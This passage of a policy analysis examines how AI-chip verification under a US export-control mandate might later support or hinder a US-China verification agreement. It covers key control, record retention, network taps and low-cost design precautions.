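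Chip verification would also have to work at a much larger scale. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 63,000 for every station in the nuclear-test network. In 1997, the commission's experts planned site surveys for 55 stations in one year and expected most of the surveys for seismic stations to cost about $100,000 each. Inspectors could visit large data centres at a similar cost, but they would have to check the chips inside by sampling.

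Control of the keys differs for a related reason: governments were writing the specifications for the treaty's few hundred stations. The experts could therefore require a private key that nobody knew and distribute the matching public key as soon as the station generated it. For AI chips, the manufacturer sets the specifications, and Intel's move to customer-run verifiers did not change that. No seismometer maker has had comparable control over the treaty's data.

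Nuclear-test data is also easier to share. Most of it concerns earthquakes. Porth quotes an American official as saying that every state has a right to "everything", including the software, whereas the IAEA restricts access. Records of a country's chips are more sensitive, so states would probably want access limits closer to those for ships or nuclear plants.

The United States hosted the prototype of the nuclear-test monitoring system, but its rivals joined long before the design was final. Moscow ran one of the four centres in the early trial. In the 1997 working group, a Russian expert led the on-site inspection work, and a Chinese expert was responsible for the criteria for screening out natural events. With the 1973 safeguards agreement, the IAEA instead had to work with an existing European system, but the two had a common purpose. NVIDIA has already chosen the root key, evidence format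 and verification services for its AI chips without China, while Chinese companies and evaluators have been writing their own standards.

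## Does the first architecture limit shared control later?

When the United States handed over the nuclear-test data centre and the ship-tracking exchange, it was carrying out plans that the other countries had accepted early on. The Chip Security Act contains no such plan. If the United States builds a verification system for export control and later wants an agreement with China, it may find some of its early decisions hard to undo. No single paper seems to make the full argument for this worry, but it would run as follows:

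1. An export-control mandate will settle how American chips are verified before any treaty exists.
2. Some of the choices made then will be costly or impossible to reverse.
3. China will not rely on a system that the United States alone controls.
4. A later agreement would need that system.

If all four claims are true, decisions that Commerce and NVIDIA make in 2027 could delay or weaken an agreement years later. The claim about timing has good support. The claim that an agreement would need this particular system is the weakest.

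### Mandate before treaty

The bill gives Commerce a year from enactment to require a verification mechanism, and talks with China are much further from producing anything similar. The talks grew out of the Beijing summit in May 2026, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* describes them as vulnerable to disagreements over issues including access and verification. In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". Neither quoted passage mentions verification, nor does the short account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*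 (2026). Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

The November talks added little on this subject. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue would share testing methods and create the alert channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of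 military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that will work. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Researchers outside government have gone further. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn AI governance goals into claims that each can check. It discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and encourages research and development that both sides could trust. It also says the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. A treaty based on these mechanisms is unlikely to exist before Commerce's deadline.

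The mandate will therefore probably come first, but it may not limit later choices much. The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed, which Rehman quotes, asks for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A year is too short to design and produce a new chip. AI hardware has lead times of years, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Commerce would have to start with audits, company declarations or software for existing chips, and software is fairly easy to replace.

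A later law could lock in much more of the architecture. If manufacturers implemented the licence check in Foster's planned bill by building one authority's key permanently into the hardware, transferring control of the check to another authority under a treaty would require replacing the chips or adding a device to them.

### What can still be changed

The choices below run roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse. This order is a judgement based on how the systems work, because nobody has yet tried to convert a national chip verifier to shared control.

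| Early choice | How to change it later | What could stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Server addresses and hosting | Update the software and move the service | Nothing, if the old operator cooperates |
| Data formats | Write a converter or update the software | Details that the old format left out |
| Contracts, secrecy duties and legal limits on sharing | Renegotiate, or pass a new law | Older records that companies supplied in confidence |
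| Retention of records | Start keeping them | Everything that nobody kept |
| Keys and recipients fixed in hardware | Sell new chips, or recall and retrofit old ones | Shared checks on old chips that remain in service |

Moving a server is easy if the software can look up its new address, but harder if the address is in the chip's firmware and only the manufacturer can sign an update. A cooperative manufacturer could sign one with the new address, though machines that never install it would keep the old one.

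A data format causes problems later mainly when it omits information. Suppose the first system records only that a chip passed a location check and was within 500 km of Singapore. If a later treaty limits the number of chips at each site, software can convert those records to the treaty's format but cannot determine which site each chip was at.

Contracts could take longer to change. A cloud company that agrees to share location data with NVIDIA and BIS has not agreed to share it with China, and it may have promised its customers secrecy. Washington could write broader terms into future contracts, but opening older records might require each company's consent or a law overriding its promises. Host countries' data laws could still block the transfer.

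Retention is unusual because a government can change the rule in a day but cannot recover attestations it has already lost. Suppose a 2030 agreement requires each country to account for every advanced chip sold since 2027. If a chip sold in 2027 cannot be found, old attestations might show that it was still running in a declared data centre in 2029. Without them, the owner could say that it broke in 2028, and an inspector would have little evidence to test that claim.

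Export-control records could help a later treaty. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an agreement should begin with a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records and any government registries. They expect high coverage because fairly few multinational companies hold most of the chips, and export rules already require them to keep records. But they also say it would be very difficult to prove that no government had a secret data centre.

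A chip's signing key may be permanent, but another state can still decide to trust it. For example, Chinese inspectors could watch an installed chip sign a nonce, record its public key and use that record instead of NVIDIA's certificate. This would not rule out that NVIDIA had kept a copy of the private key.

Permanently tying a chip to one verifier would be worse. If a chip answered only challenges signed by an American authority, or encrypted its replies so that only that authority could read them, a Chinese verifier could never check it directly. Today's NVIDIA GPUs don't appear to have this restriction, since customers can collect evidence with their own software. Intel's older SGX processors did tie customers to Intel's service, and Intel took more than six years to replace that arrangement with one that relied on new hardware.

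### How long old chips would matter

New hardware gradually makes an early mistake less important. Suppose the fleet contains *N* chips when manufacturers begin selling a design that allows several verifiers, and that it doubles every year. After *t* years the fleet contains 2ᵗ*N* chips, of which no more than *N* have the old design. The old share is therefore:

old share ≤ 1 / 2ᵗ

The old chips' share is at most half after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. The true share would be lower because some of them would have broken or been scrapped.

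The result depends heavily on the growth rate, which is hypothetical. If the fleet doubled every two years instead, old chips could still make up half of it after two years. Their share also starts to fall only when the new chips go on sale, not when governments agree that they want them. With yearly doubling from the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted, an immediate design change would leave up to 20.2 million old chips in a fleet of 80.8 million after two years. If the new design took two years to reach the market, manufacturers would by then have sold another 60.6 million chips with the old design. Two years after that, old chips would still be a quarter of the fleet, but there could be 80.8 million of them.

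If a quarter of the chips were old, they would usually provide less than a quarter of the computing power, because newer chips tend to be faster. If each new chip did twice the work of an old one, the old chips would provide one-seventh of the total. That is still a lot of computing power, and a secret cluster of 100,000 chips could be built from only about 0.5% of 20.2 million old ones.

How much this matters depends on the agreement's rules. Aarne and Petrie think that a state would have to compromise many chips to evade limits on AI development, but that a few could be enough to break rules on deploying or fine-tuning a model. Smuggling a powerful model out of the controlled system might take only one compromised chip. So an agreement on large training runs could tolerate some poorly verified old chips more easily than an agreement on how people use existing models.

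Governments could also register old chips, inspect them at random to make sure that nobody has assembled them into a large unregistered cluster, and recall some to fit better security hardware, as Aarne and Petrie propose. These measures would add cost and require more access to data centres, but they would let governments check old chips even if the first verifier was American.

### Building on an export-control system

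China has good reasons to reject a verifier under sole American control, but it might accept parts of one if the United States no longer had sole control. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing interim standard" based on existing technology. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) makes a similar recommendation based on nuclear treaties: build an initial, incomplete verification system, with the legal authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly if governments later find the political will.

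On this view, national deployment could make shared control easier by training operators and showing how often chips fail when no one is cheating. The failure rate matters because frequent false alarms give a cheater an excuse, and Cankaya warns that an inspecting party that treats every fault as cheating will soon wreck the agreement. The remedy is to test a system until its usual errors and their causes are known. Several years of American export checks could supply much of that experience, although most of it would come from owners who were not trying to deceive the system.

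Aarne and Petrie doubt that adapting existing technology for FlexHEG would be enough, though they agree it might seem cheaper and faster. They note that commercial designers work in a hurry and plan for weaker attackers than states. A company may also have built its security functions so deeply into its own processors that governments could not easily require other manufacturers to copy them. Customers are often poorly equipped to judge the security of the chips they buy. A suspicious state might reject even a carefully reviewed design and insist on starting again.

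Aarne and Petrie think reviewers could probably check the firmware, software and logical design of an existing security processor after the fact, and that engineers could adapt them without great difficulty. They have more doubts about the tamper-proof enclosure, which is the part most likely to need a new, joint design. They also suggest using open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which develop security components for chips. If American export controls encouraged manufacturers to use published components, China could later inspect them and perhaps keep them. A closed system would give China much less to build on.

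If two countries lack verification that both accept, they might still sign a narrower agreement. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive verification. An unsuitable chip verifier could similarly lead the two countries to limit only things they could observe from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres, and leave out rules that needed evidence from the chips.

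### Agreements that would not need the verifier

Chip attestation would do little to help verify the main commitments that the United States and China have announced so far. It can show which firmware a chip loaded, but not whether an officer approved a military strike or whether a government reported an AI incident promptly. Restrictions on AI research would also cover much more than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible ways to verify them, and argues that a durable halt to AI development would have to address algorithms and data as well as computing power.

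Even an agreement on chips might not rely much on the American export system. That system covers American chips abroad, while a treaty would also have to cover chips in the United States and Chinese chips in China. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced NVIDIA chip they could buy with a licence, as China tried to build its own supply. If that continues, NVIDIA's design choices will affect what China can learn about American data centres much more than they affect American checks on China.

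Cankaya proposes a system that would not rely on the AI chips' own security features. Devices called network taps would sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside and hash the data passing through. As with published commitments for attestation records, the inspecting party would get only the hashes and could later challenge a random sample. The owner would then load the matching data onto an isolated group of computers inside its own facility, where each side would have a computer it trusted. Both computers would repeat the recorded AI computation and check it against the rules, and a result would leave the room only if their results matched.

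Both states would only have to inspect simple analogue parts, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres that copies a light signal. The system would be added to existing AI hardware, and Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% of that hardware's price, ideally below 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy.

Cankaya advises researchers to "strongly de-prioritize" designing AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. One reason is an experiment in which researchers created a hidden flaw in a chip by changing the chemical doping of its silicon. They added no circuits, and the change was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

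If the taps worked, they would make an attestation verifier largely irrelevant to one important task, finding out what a declared data centre computes. Firmware attestation does not show that anyway. But the taps would record nothing from chips in a warehouse or a secret data centre. A registry, backed by attestation or physical inspection, would still help to show whether all the known chips were behind taps.

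The proposal also needs extensive physical access. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters the building and what they touch, and sensors for suspicious radio and sound signals. Cankaya describes the draft's threat model as under-developed and does not cover how to install the system securely. The United States and China would probably find it easier to let each other receive attestations than to let each other's equipment into their most valuable data centres.

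Data retention matters for this system too. Cankaya writes that the inspecting party can challenge old samples as long as both the hashes and the underlying data remain in storage. It can also examine them with newer software, so a cheater has to guess which tricks future inspectors will recognise. If an early rule required owners to delete the data, the taps could not recover it.

Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, prefers several layers of verification that support one another, including technical checks, intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. An agreement with several layers would suffer less from a bad early choice about attestation. Different schemes need different equipment, such as network taps, power monitors and ways to prove that a machine has erased its memory. Harack similarly thinks existing hardware is enough to verify some AI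 agreements, while others need major investment in new infrastructure.

### Cheap precautions and what they cost

It would still be sensible to prevent mistakes in 2027 that would be much harder to fix in 2030. Commerce could require five precautions without giving China access to anything now. Nobody appears to have measured their effect on export enforcement, so the drawbacks described below are estimates based on how the systems work.

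Each chip's software could keep an updatable list of parties that may challenge it and receive its signed replies. At first the list might contain only Commerce's chosen operator. A treaty could later add a Chinese or international verifier. The risk for export enforcement is that a hacker who added a name could collect evidence from the whole fleet. Commerce would therefore have to protect the update process, perhaps by requiring two signatures. Each legitimate addition would also create another place from which details about suspicious chips could leak.

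Publishing the message and record formats would let another state write its own verifier. Smugglers could read the formats too, but anyone who owns a chip can already study the messages it sends. Delay would probably be the bigger drawback, since a manufacturer that had promised a stable format would need to document changes and give other users time to adapt. Commerce could allow exceptions for urgent security fixes.

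**Exportable evidence.** The operator would keep each chip's signed reply and each landmark's signed timing, not just a pass or fail, in a form that someone else could recheck. If one check took 10 kilobytes and a million chips answered every day, a year's evidence would take up 3.65 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Secrecy would be harder than storage, because a detailed archive is more useful to a spy than a list of passes. Commerce could encrypt the archive and keep full evidence for only a random sample of checks, but sampling would leave a later inspector with less evidence to recheck.

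With independent logs, outside witnesses would sign regular hashes of the records. China could then check in 2030 that nobody had rewritten the records from 2027, but not that those records were accurate in the first place. Investigators could no longer quietly remove an entry, for example to protect an informant, and would have to add a sealed correction instead. Commerce would also need to add dummy entries so that smugglers couldn't tell how many checks it was running.

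**Replaceable operators.** Commerce could require the operator to hand over its source code, records and instructions when its contract ends, and to practise the transfer beforehand. That would cost money and take staff away from investigating leads. Checks might also be less reliable during a real transfer, which smugglers could exploit. Running the old and new systems side by side for a while would reduce that risk, as it did for the nuclear-test data, but would mean paying for both.

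If Commerce could take only two of these steps, it should keep signed evidence and avoid permanently tying any chip to one recipient. Delaying either would leave gaps that a later agreement could not fill. Better formats and easier transfers can wait, as long as someone keeps enough information to convert the records later.

The system could lose its political support if it were openly designed for China's access. Supporters of the Chip Security Act want to keep advanced chips out of China, and Commerce tightened its restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Even the modest agreement on incident alerts met some reluctance. In September, Trump said he was wary of adding guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A clause that named China as a future recipient might lead Congress to drop location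 checks, and then neither country would have records to share.

Most of the precautions have domestic uses, which would make them easier to defend. Documented formats and replaceable operators would keep Commerce from depending on NVIDIA, and independent logs would help it catch a corrupt employee. The list of recipients is more sensitive. Congress could require its own approval before Commerce added any foreign government, which would keep the option open without committing to use it.
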